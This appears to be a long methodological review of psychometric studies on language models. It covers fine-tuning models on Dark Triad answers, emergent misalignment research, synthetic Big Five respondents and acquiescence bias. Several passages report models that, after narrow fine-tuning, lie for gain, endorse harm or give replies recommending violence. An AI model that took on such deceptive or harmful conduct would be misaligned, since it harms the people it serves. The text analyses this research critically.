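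### Harm in moral dilemmas

The dilemmas are a better answer to the paraphrase objection, because no training item resembles them. They come in two versions. In an incongruent dilemma, the harmful action brings enough benefit that someone who judges actions by their results would accept it, but someone who follows a rule against harming people would refuse. In a congruent dilemma, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both would refuse. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used 20 such dilemmas, including one about smothering a baby to avoid capture and one about hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

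Psychologists designed the two versions to separate concern for results from reluctance to do harm. If *C* and *I* are the shares of congruent and incongruent dilemmas in which the respondent rejects harm, the standard formulas are

concern for results = *C* − *I*

reluctance to harm = *I* / (1 − (*C* − *I*))

For the untrained models, *C* is 0.777 and *I* is 0.504, so concern for results is 0.27 and reluctance to harm is 0.69. For the models trained on all dark items, the values are 0.28 and 0.39. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that the trained models gave results about as much weight as before but were much less reluctant to do harm, as one would expect of a callous respondent.

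There are less interesting ways to get a higher harm rate, however. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models follow instructions poorly, so some answers may have been close to random. Accepting harm also means saying that the action should be taken, so a habit of saying yes would have the same effect. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the incongruent dilemmas if it accounts for the whole rise in the congruent ones:

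| | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| 79% of answers become coin flips | 44.3% | 49.9% |
| 28% of answers become "yes" | 44.3% | 63.9% |
| Models trained on all dark items | 44.3% | 71.9% |

Random answering can't explain the results, because it would have left the incongruent rate unchanged. A tendency to answer yes comes closer but falls 8 points short, and the balanced training answers make such a tendency unlikely.

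A more worrying result comes from Berg and Lulla, who steered one of the same base models, Llama 3.3 70B. Amplifying internal features associated with dark answers raised harm endorsement in congruent dilemmas from 20% to 48%. But suppressing those features, which should have made the model kinder, also raised it, to 40%, while the SD3 score barely moved. Almost any disturbance to that model seems to have increased harm endorsement. It is therefore more useful to compare the dark models with the light models than with the untrained ones, though Lulla and colleagues plot the light models' harm rates without stating the values.

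### Lying for gain

In the deception game, models trained on all dark items told an average of 1.44 lies for gain in three trials, up from 1.03, but were almost as truthful as before when the truth helped the receiver. If the extra lies had come from random answers, helpful truths would have fallen to about 1.6. The models told 2.31, so they seem to have distinguished between the two situations. A selfish sender has little reason to lie when the truth helps the receiver, so the very small effect there isn't evidence against a change of trait.

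Random answers are harder to rule out for the narcissism models. They averaged 1.62 lies and 1.81 helpful truths, while coin flips would average 1.5 of each. Lulla and colleagues describe this group as the most deceptive, but its answers may just have been the least consistent.

In Berg and Lulla's version of the game, neither their steering nor a prompt telling the model to be Machiavellian changed the answers, although the prompt raised the model's SD3 score to 4.66. The game may therefore be a poor detector of dishonesty in some models.

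### One trait or general nastiness?

If the training had induced three separate traits, each set of items should have had its largest effect on its own trait. The SD3 scores show very little of this:

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
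| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every group scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever its training. The untrained models also scored highest on that trait, so gains are a fairer measure. The trait that gained most was also the same whatever the training. Psychopathy rose most in every group, and it rose more after training on Machiavellianism (1.70 points) than after training on psychopathy (1.42).

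Some training sets were stronger overall than others, and some scales were easier to move. Subtracting both effects leaves the extra gain on the trait that each set was meant to teach. This extra gain was 0.05 points for Machiavellianism, 0.22 for narcissism and 0.04 for psychopathy, compared with an average gain of 1.21 in the three single-trait groups. Narcissism had the largest extra gain, and its training set also had the most obvious paraphrases of its scale.

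Machiavellianism and psychopathy also go together in people, as Lulla and colleagues note, but not to this extent. The SD3's scales for the two traits correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, so someone well above average on one is usually only moderately above average on the other. When training meant to teach Machiavellianism raises psychopathy even more, the result looks more like a shift toward general nastiness.

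The effects on the other tests seem to depend somewhat on which trait was trained. Machiavellianism training raised harm endorsement on congruent dilemmas the most, to 54.0%, compared with 40.3% for narcissism training. The narcissism models gave themselves the highest scores for understanding other people's emotions (4.16, against 3.62 for untrained models), which fits a boastful character, whether or not the scores are accurate.

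Lulla and colleagues see parallels with their own study of 318 people, where lying for gain was among the predictors of narcissism. But their statistical model for narcissism had a cross-validated *R*² of −0.09, which means it predicted new people's scores slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. This makes the narcissism result a weak standard for judging whether language models resemble people.

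Finer measurement might reveal differences that the SD3 missed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separately measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehavior often had very different profiles. Researchers need this kind of breakdown to support a claim about a particular trait, and they also need evidence that the target trait changed more than related traits.

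### Seven base models, not hundreds of participants

Each dark variant has 35 runs, five for each of seven models, but the statistical tests treated every run as a separate observation. The tests' degrees of freedom imply 366 runs in total, although the design as described gives 315 (9 × 7 × 5).

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated runs of a model as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that answers identically every time. Repeating the test then adds no information, but counting every repetition can make the *p*-value arbitrarily small.

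A standard formula shows how much this could matter here. If *m* runs come from each model and the correlation between runs of the same model is *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 35, *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.9, the answer is 7.6, or hardly more than the number of base models. Even seven may be generous, because four of them are closely related OpenAI models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around independent units for this reason.

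The SD3 result would probably survive a stricter analysis. If training had no real effect, the scores of all seven base models would move in the same direction only 1.6% of the time (2/2<sup>7</sup>). Reporting the change for each base model would be enough to check this. The differences between the dark variants are much less certain. The narcissism models told 0.19 more lies than the Machiavellianism models, which is about one standard error even if all 35 runs count as independent.

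The base models may also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. After psychopathy training, the affective dissonance score averaged 2.89 with a standard deviation of 1.68, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5. If half of the runs had stayed at the untrained level of 4.64 and half had fallen to 1.14, the average would be the same and the standard deviation would be 1.75. Training probably changed some models a lot and others very little. OpenAI's models, which were trained without the 20 banned items, might have changed less, but confirming that would require separate results for each base model.

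### Short answers and an instruction to emulate

Every test asked for a number or a choice between two options. The fine-tuned models had learned to give one of two stock replies, and Lulla and colleagues say the models overfitted to these short formats and were of limited general use. The results don't show how the models would write an email or advise a user. The tests of "behavior" record which option a model picked in a described situation, which is stronger evidence of behavior than a self-rating but much weaker than observing what the model does.

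Domingues and colleagues tested coherence and general ability as well as misbehavior, so they could tell a change in behavior from damage to the model. The same checks would have been useful here.

The training setup also included a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. It described the model as simulating personality profiles for research and said "you will emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". Lulla and colleagues added it to keep the models from sticking too closely to the training answers, but it is an instruction to generalize. If the prompt was also present during the tests, the models were playing a character on request, and the training items specified which one. It is unclear from the paper whether the untrained models received the same prompt.

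The prompt can't explain why the dark and light models moved in opposite directions on the SD3, since both were trained with it. It could explain why training on so few items had such broad effects. Repeating the tests without the prompt would show how much of that breadth depends on it.

Another of Berg and Lulla's results shows why the SD3 alone could not have established a wider change. They compared two ways of choosing internal features to amplify. One set came from contrasting the model's dark and prosocial responses to the same 140 items, and the other from searching the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic". They then tested the model on the SD3 and on 12 new scenarios about exploitation, aggression and similar conduct, scoring both from 1 to 5:

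| Condition | SD3 | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features from contrasting responses, low strength | 2.72 | 1.60 |
| Features from contrasting responses, high strength | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Features from label search, high strength | 2.96 | 1.33 |

The features from the label search raised the SD3 score more than the low-strength contrast features did, but had no effect on the model's choices in the scenarios. A model can therefore describe itself as having darker traits without choosing differently.

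### A precedent in emergent misalignment

The idea that fine-tuning on a few dozen questionnaire answers could affect a model's moral choices has a well-studied precedent. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's replies were misaligned, including some that recommended violence. The original model gave no misaligned replies to these questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

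This evidence is stronger than that from the Dark Triad experiment in one important respect, because the models wrote free-form answers. In the controls, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The flaws alone were evidently not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the flaws made the difference.

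Emergent misalignment also depends on how similar the test is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the base model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. The farther a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

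Li, Dai and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that the models adopt a general "evil persona". When they prompted models to act evil without fine-tuning them, distance from the training data had no consistent effect. Lulla and colleagues favor the persona explanation for their models, but the effects were smaller on tests less similar to the training data, which would also fit an explanation based on distance. All of their tests had short, fixed answers like those in training, so the effects on ordinary conversation could well be even smaller.

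A researcher could easily adapt one of Betley and colleagues' controls by keeping the items and the dark answers but changing the question to how a ruthless person would respond. If models trained this way still endorsed more harm, exposure to dark answers alone would be enough to explain the result. If they didn't, the result would depend on the models having learned to give those answers as their own.

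## Training on 30 items and testing on unseen items, a second inventory and other constructs

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco trained their models on 30 of an inventory's 50 items and tested them on the other 20, a check that Lulla and colleagues did not run. They also tested the models on a second inventory and on questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. These are probably the most complete held-out tests anyone has run after training on inventory answers.

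They wanted to simulate a whole population of human respondents, rather than give one model a character, so that psychologists could try out a new questionnaire before giving it to people. Recognizing the trait behind an item and answering to match an assigned profile are therefore part of the task, not a flaw in the evidence.

### Learning from real people's answers

The training answers came from 15,775 people who took a 50-item Big Five inventory online around 2012. The inventory has ten items per trait, all from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Milano and Marocco trained on six items per trait and held back four.

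They summarized each person's answers as a profile of five numbers, one for each trait. A small network turned the profile into eight vectors that went in front of the item's text, much as in *FATE-5*. LoRA adapters adjusted the last 12 layers of the frozen language model, either Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3 8B. The system learned to predict the number from 1 to 5 that the person had chosen.

Real answers are less consistent than the rule-based ones in *FATE-5* or the uniformly dark ones that Lulla and colleagues used. An extravert may still give a 3 to "I am the life of the party", and a model can learn from many such answers how closely responses to each item follow the trait it measures.

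To create a synthetic respondent, Milano and Marocco drew a random profile from a distribution that matched the human profiles. They then drew an answer to each item from the probabilities that the model gave to the five digits. Always taking the most probable digit would have produced identical answers for everyone with the same profile. They trained each of the two models five times with different random seeds, producing ten trained systems.

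### Tucker congruence

The main test was whether the items go together in the synthetic answers as they do in people's answers. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that account for the correlations among many items. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number that expresses how strongly the item reflects it. Milano and Marocco ran the same five-factor analysis on the human and the synthetic answers, paired up the factors and calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient for each pair. If *h*<sub>j</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> are the loadings of item *j* in the human and the synthetic data, the coefficient is

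*φ* = Σ *h*<sub>j</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub> / √(Σ *h*<sub>j</sub>² × Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional, even if one set is much smaller than the other. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and above 0.95 two factors count as equal. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, explain that these thresholds come from the averaged judgments of experienced factor analysts, whose individual ratings varied widely. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95 as mostly rules of thumb.

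Suppose a human factor loads equally on four items and not at all on the rest, and the model's factor is the same except that its loading on one of the four is zero. The congruence is then 3/√(4 × 3), or 0.87. "Fair" similarity can therefore mean that a quarter of a trait's items no longer measure it.

### From trained items to a second inventory

The table gives the average congruence over the five factors. The last column compares two random halves of the human sample, which is about the best that any simulation could achieve:

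| Test items | Synthetic and human answers | Two human half-samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trained IPIP items | 0.986 | – |
| 20 unseen IPIP items | 0.850 (Qwen), 0.873 (Llama) | 0.988 |
| 60 items of the BFI-2 | 0.806 (Qwen), 0.803 (Llama) | 0.984 |

Congruence falls by more than 0.1 on unseen items, so the first row alone would make the synthetic population seem more similar to people than it is. Scale length could contribute to the drop, because the unseen set has only four items per trait, compared with six in the trained set, and short scales can give less stable factors. But congruence between two groups of people is still 0.988 on the same 20 unseen items, so Milano and Marocco interpret the drop as a real loss of structure.

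Congruence falls most for neuroticism, to 0.74 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. The two halves of the human sample reach 0.98 on the same items, so the items are not the cause. The correlations between factors have the right pattern, partly because the random profiles were built with the human correlations, but their values are about three times as far from the human ones as the two human half-samples are from each other.

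Some of the unseen items may have been near-paraphrases of trained ones. Yanitski and Westbury analyzed the wording of the same 50 items and flagged 11 redundant pairs, each within a single trait, such as "I change my mood a lot" and "I have frequent mood swings". If six of a trait's ten items are chosen at random for training, the chance that a given pair is split between training and test is 2 × 6 × 4/(10 × 9), or 53%. On average, about six of the 11 pairs would be split, and 0.85 would then overstate how well the model handles new content.

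The BFI-2 is a more independent test here than it was in *FATE-5*, because it shares no items with the IPIP inventory. Their content still overlaps somewhat. For example, the IPIP inventory has "I don't talk a lot" and the BFI-2 has "Tends to be quiet". The test may be too strict in one respect, because the human answers to the BFI-2 came from 1,733 people who took a Czech translation, while the model read the items in English. The human figure of 0.984 compares Czech respondents with each other, so it doesn't allow for differences due to language. The result for Llama is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five training runs, compared with 0.01 for Qwen.

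### What each part of the system contributes

Milano and Marocco also tested Qwen with parts of the system missing. For the persona prompts, they gave the untrained model the profile as text, either as numbers ("Extraversion: 1.05") or in words ("Extraversion: very high"). In another control, they replaced the language model with a small network and trained it on the same human answers. This network received the profile and a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item's meaning.

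| System | 20 unseen IPIP items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model (one run) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Persona prompt, numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Persona prompt, words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Trained network without a language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Untrained model, no profile | 0.28 | 0.23 |

This model's existing ability to play a described person can't account for the trained result, because training beat the better persona prompt by 0.35 on the unseen IPIP items and by 0.17 on the BFI-2. But the benefit of training shrinks as the test becomes less like the training items.

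Persona prompting is also a weak baseline for this kind of test. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the attributes of real participants in a European survey. In the two models they tested, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the answers as the same attributes did in people. Answers this predictable leave little room for the differences between items that factor analysis depends on. In addition, Qwen2.5 1.5B is a very small model, and a larger one might follow a profile much better.

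A statistical model that copies the patterns in other people's answers is a harder baseline to beat. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 persona-prompted models with baselines of this type on a survey of Lithuanian employees. On their overall index of similarity to human data, the best language model scored 0.81 and the best-known of the simple baselines, a Gaussian copula, scored 0.82. These baselines need human answers to the same items they are tested on, so they can't simulate answers to a questionnaire that nobody has taken, which is where a trained language model could be useful.

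The control without a language model tests whether the human profiles and the sampling procedure could produce the right structure by themselves. Evidently they don't, since the small network learned something about its 30 training items but predicted the unseen ones barely better than guessing. Milano and Marocco conclude that the language model's knowledge from pretraining is essential. That knowledge may include the items and their scoring keys as well as the meaning of the words.

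They also infer that a generic sentence embedding carries little usable information about how people will answer new items. This goes too far, because the network had only 30 sentences to learn from. Yanitski and Westbury factor-analyzed the similarities between embeddings of all 50 items, using a much larger embedding model and no human answers at all. They then compared the resulting factors with those from 874,434 people:

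| Factor | Wording alone (50 items) | Trained Qwen (20 unseen items) | Trained Llama (20 unseen items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Agreeableness | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Neuroticism | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The wording analysis had an easier test than the trained models, because the human answers in that comparison were already reverse-scored. It only had to identify which items belong together, not the direction in which each is scored. Still, the table suggests that a good part of the Big Five structure can be recovered from the similarity of the sentences. The trained models' clearest advantage is on extraversion and agreeableness, whose items both describe dealings with other people. Separating the two traits seems to require knowing how people answer,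 or at least knowing more than how similar the sentences are.

### Leakage through labels and checkpoint selection

Milano and Marocco disclose two ways in which the 20 unseen items influenced training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists this type of problem, a lack of clean separation between training and test data, first in its taxonomy.

One leak comes from the profiles. The researchers calculated each person's five numbers from all 50 answers, including those to the 20 unseen items. Someone who agreed with an unseen neuroticism item therefore received a higher neuroticism number, and the model learned to predict answers to the 30 trained items from that number. Although the model was never trained on answers to the unseen item, that item helped define the dimension on which the model placed people, and the test then measured how well the item fitted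 that dimension.

The other leak is in the choice of model. Researchers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that performs best on data outside the training set. Milano and Marocco chose the checkpoint that best predicted people's answers to the 20 unseen items, then used the same items to report how well the model handles unseen items.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call model selection on test data "oracle" selection. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, and they ask researchers to label results that depend on it. When they reported such results, they used only the final checkpoint of each run to limit how much the test data could influence the choice of model.

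Neither leak is likely to have changed the result much. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced different leaks into the analysis of 2,047 datasets and measured the effect on AUC, a classifier score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Using the full dataset for preparatory steps, including a close relative of factor analysis, changed the score by 0.005 or less in all but one case, where it lowered the score slightly. Stopping training when the test score was highest added 0.008 on average. Picking whichever of several model configurations scored best on the test data added 0.040, so the bias depends on how much there is to choose from.

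Roth studied leaked rows in tables of data, and rows would correspond to people here. The leak in *Beyond Persona Prompting* involves questions instead, and only 20 of them, so the comparison offers some reassurance that the selection bias is small but can't be used to estimate it. Milano and Marocco give two further arguments that it is small. They chose checkpoints by how well the model predicted single answers, which is a different measure from congruence, and they didn't use the BFI-2 to choose. The BFI-2 figure of 0.80 is therefore safer to cite.

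Both leaks would also be easy to remove. The researchers could calculate the profiles from the 30 training items and set aside five of those 30 for choosing the checkpoint. The 20 test items would then have no influence on the model.

### Grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination

The random profiles already contain the human correlations among the five traits, so the synthetic population might merely reproduce them. Milano and Marocco therefore gave 1,000 synthetic respondents questionnaires on four other constructs that nothing in the training data linked to the Big Five.

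They correlated each questionnaire's score with the five trait scores and compared these five correlations with published ones. For grit, or persistence toward long-term goals, the published correlations with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism are 0.06, 0.77, 0.20, 0.24 and −0.40. The synthetic ones were 0.39, 0.54, 0.21, 0.38 and −0.36. These two lists correlate at 0.88, and the average for the four questionnaires was 0.87. In all four, the synthetic correlation for the trait with the strongest published link had the same sign as the published one.

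A much simpler rule also does well, which makes this result less impressive. It is based only on the assumption that neuroticism is undesirable and the other four traits are desirable. It predicts the same positive correlation with each of those four traits and an equally large negative correlation with neuroticism. For procrastination, it reverses all the signs.

| Questionnaire | Trained Qwen | Desirability only | Wording only |
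|---|---|---|---|
| Grit | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Self-esteem | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Leadership | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Procrastination | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

The desirability rule matches the trained model on self-esteem and leadership and always gets the sign of the main trait right. With only five numbers to compare, the result depends heavily on whether neuroticism differs from the other four traits, which the rule gets right by design. If Milano and Marocco had not reported this baseline, readers could easily have mistaken a correlation of 0.87 for strong evidence.

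Desirability also helps explain why language models differ in their questionnaire scores. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. This component was related partly to how socially desirable the items were and partly to whether they described inner experience. However, these were differences between models, not between respondents simulated by one model.

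### What the regression adds

To remove the shared effect of desirability, Milano and Marocco predicted each questionnaire score from all five traits at once. The coefficients below estimate how many standard deviations the score changes when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other four stay the same. They are averages over the ten trained systems:

| Questionnaire | O | C | E | A | N | Expected trait has the largest coefficient |
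|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grit | 0.16 | **0.36** | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.18 | 10 of 10 |
| Leadership | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.44** | 0.16 | 0.08 | 10 of 10 |
| Procrastination | −0.06 | **−0.37** | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.35 | 6 of 10 |
| Self-esteem | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.16 | **−0.29** | 5 of 10 |

(The columns are the initials of the five traits, and the expected trait is in bold.)

A general tendency toward desirable answers can make one trait dominate, although Milano and Marocco argue otherwise. If all five trait scores reflected desirability and one did so with less noise, that one would receive the largest coefficient. But it would then dominate every questionnaire. Conscientiousness leads for grit and extraversion leads for leadership in all ten systems, which desirability alone can't explain.

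The researchers acknowledge that the other two questionnaires are weaker evidence. For procrastination, neuroticism is almost as important as conscientiousness. For self-esteem, three traits have nearly equal coefficients. This roughly matches findings in people, but it is also close to what the desirability rule would predict.

For grit there is a direct comparison with people. In a public dataset, 4,029 people had answered both the grit items and the same IPIP items, so the researchers could score them exactly as they scored the synthetic respondents from Qwen:

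| Trait | Correlation with grit: people | Correlation with grit: synthetic | Coefficient: people | Coefficient: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Neuroticism | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.15 |

The trained model's correlations agree with the human ones at 0.93, and its regression coefficients at 0.94. The desirability rule agrees with the same human figures at 0.84 for the correlations but only 0.68 for the coefficients. The regression therefore distinguishes the trained model from the rule much better than the simple correlations do, and the grit result still holds.

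Some bias toward desirable answers still remains. In people, openness is almost unrelated to grit, but among the synthetic respondents the correlation is 0.37, which would mislead a researcher who relied on them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar problem with persona-prompted models, which produced significant results on four of seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data. All four constructs in *Beyond Persona Prompting* have well-known links to the Big Five. Adding a construct with no such links would have shown how readily the model produces false ones.

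Another problem is that the two successful questionnaires overlap in content with the traits meant to predict them. One of the grit items is "I finish whatever I begin". Yanitski and Westbury wrote a nearly identical sentence, "I finish what I start", to illustrate their software, which scored it as a good fit for conscientiousness. They also cite evidence that grit and conscientiousness correlate strongly in people. The leadership items are about leading and being assertive, and psychologists usually count assertiveness as part of extraversion.

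This overlap could explain why extraversion correlates at 0.65 with self-described leadership among the synthetic respondents, about twice the published correlation of 0.31 with emerging as a leader. To do well on either questionnaire, the model may only have had to recognize conscientiousness or extraversion under another name.

Milano and Marocco partly answer this, since their baseline that used only the wording of the items did badly, scoring 0.14 for grit. But that baseline may have been weak because it relied on the scoring key to give reverse-keyed items the opposite sign, and embeddings don't represent opposites well. When Yanitski and Westbury reversed the embeddings of such items, the correlation between the similarity of two items and the way people answered them fell from 0.43 to 0.14. A better check would be to remove the grit items that closely resemble conscientiousness items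 and see whether the link remains.

Even with the overlap, the trained model had to apply a profile to sentences it had not been trained on, and its answers on grit were close to those of people with such profiles. This is good evidence that training on 30 items can teach a model more than how to answer those items. But all four questionnaires used the same rating-scale format as the training data, and the researchers did not test whether a synthetic respondent with high conscientiousness would write differently from one with low conscientiousness.

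## Reverse-keyed items and the separation of trait from response bias

Every questionnaire in Milano and Marocco's study used a rating scale, and a model can lean toward one end of such a scale for reasons unrelated to the trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk-taking questionnaires to 56 language models and found that this response bias accounted for most of the differences between the models. They could separate the bias from the traits because a trait has opposite effects on answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

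### Two means and two estimates

Meyer and colleagues assume that respondent *i* answers item *j* with

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *m* + *k*<sub>j</sub>(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) + *b*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), *θ* is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is random noise. The key *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. *b* is positive for respondents who tend to agree and negative for those who tend to disagree.

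Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If *M*<sub>f</sub> and *M*<sub>r</sub> are the average ratings on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any reversal, then

*M*<sub>f</sub> = *θ* + *b*

*M*<sub>r</sub> = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

*θ* = *m* + (*M*<sub>f</sub> − *M*<sub>r</sub>)/2

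*b* = (*M*<sub>f</sub> + *M*<sub>r</sub>)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.6 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. It agrees strongly that it is outgoing, but it also agrees that it is quiet. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, and the bias estimate is 8.4/2 − 3 = 1.2. A scale with only forward-keyed items would give this model 4.6, and one with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. The BFI's mix of five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items would give 3.7, which is still 0.3 too high.

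The BFI-2 handles this bias better than the BFI. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that each BFI-2 scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the bias cancels out of the score. But a researcher who wants to measure the bias still has to report the means of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately.

### Models differ in bias, people in traits

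The main test used a 300-item Big Five inventory on which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. Answers to the inventory from 20,993 people were already available. The test covered 56 models. Of these, 46 had downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model received each item in a new conversation.

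For each trait, Meyer and colleagues correlated respondents' average scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward-keyed items score low on reverse-keyed ones, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, both averages rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive. The correlations ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism in people, and from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion in models.

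The correlation also gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. Under the response model, the covariance of the two means is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. Apart from noise, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of those two. The correlation *ρ* is the first quantity divided by the second, so

share due to bias = (1 + *ρ*)/2

This works out at 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for the people.

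Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, which is pure response bias. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81% of any one model's score is bias. If safety training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to the differences, however agreeable they all were. This is probably not the main explanation, though, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits.

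Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

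### Choosing items to make a profile

Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them choices between gambles. Gambles can be reverse-keyed too, by making the risky option B in one problem and A in the next. A respondent who likes risk will then switch letters, while one who just prefers the letter B will keep choosing B.

Across all 29 measures, the models' answers showed an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.95) between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items, which psychologists use as a sign that the items measure the same thing. In people, the relationship was much weaker, at −0.41. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good or excellent. On balanced measures, the items hardly correlated at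 all, and one alpha was −0.52.

A high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed scale is poor evidence that a language model has the trait, because a model that agrees with everything will also look highly consistent until the questionnaire includes the opposite statements.

A researcher could also produce a wanted profile by choosing the items. When Meyer and colleagues calculated each model's profile twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed ones, the results could be far apart. In the example above, an honest researcher with a forward-keyed scale would call the model very extraverted, and another with a reverse-keyed scale would call it introverted. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. (That last figure is a little flattering to people, because averaging lets those who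 tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree.)

The bias was larger on risk measures (0.51) than on personality measures (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, the apparent advantage of personality inventories comes partly from the models' familiarity with them.

For a scale without reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the response options on half of the items, so that 1 means strong agreement on some and strong disagreement on others. Nobody has tested this yet. It should reveal a preference for high digits, but it wouldn't reveal a preference for the word "agree", since a model could choose that word whichever digit it is paired with.

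### Which end of the scale?

The earlier paper *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found a consistent lean toward agreement on the 50-item inventory that Milano and Marocco later trained on. It defined "agree bias" as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items, after reversal. On a five-point scale this is *M*<sub>f</sub> − (6 − *M*<sub>r</sub>), twice Meyer and colleagues' *b*. Agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, against an average near zero for about a million people. GPT-4's value was within the human range but higher than 89% of people's.

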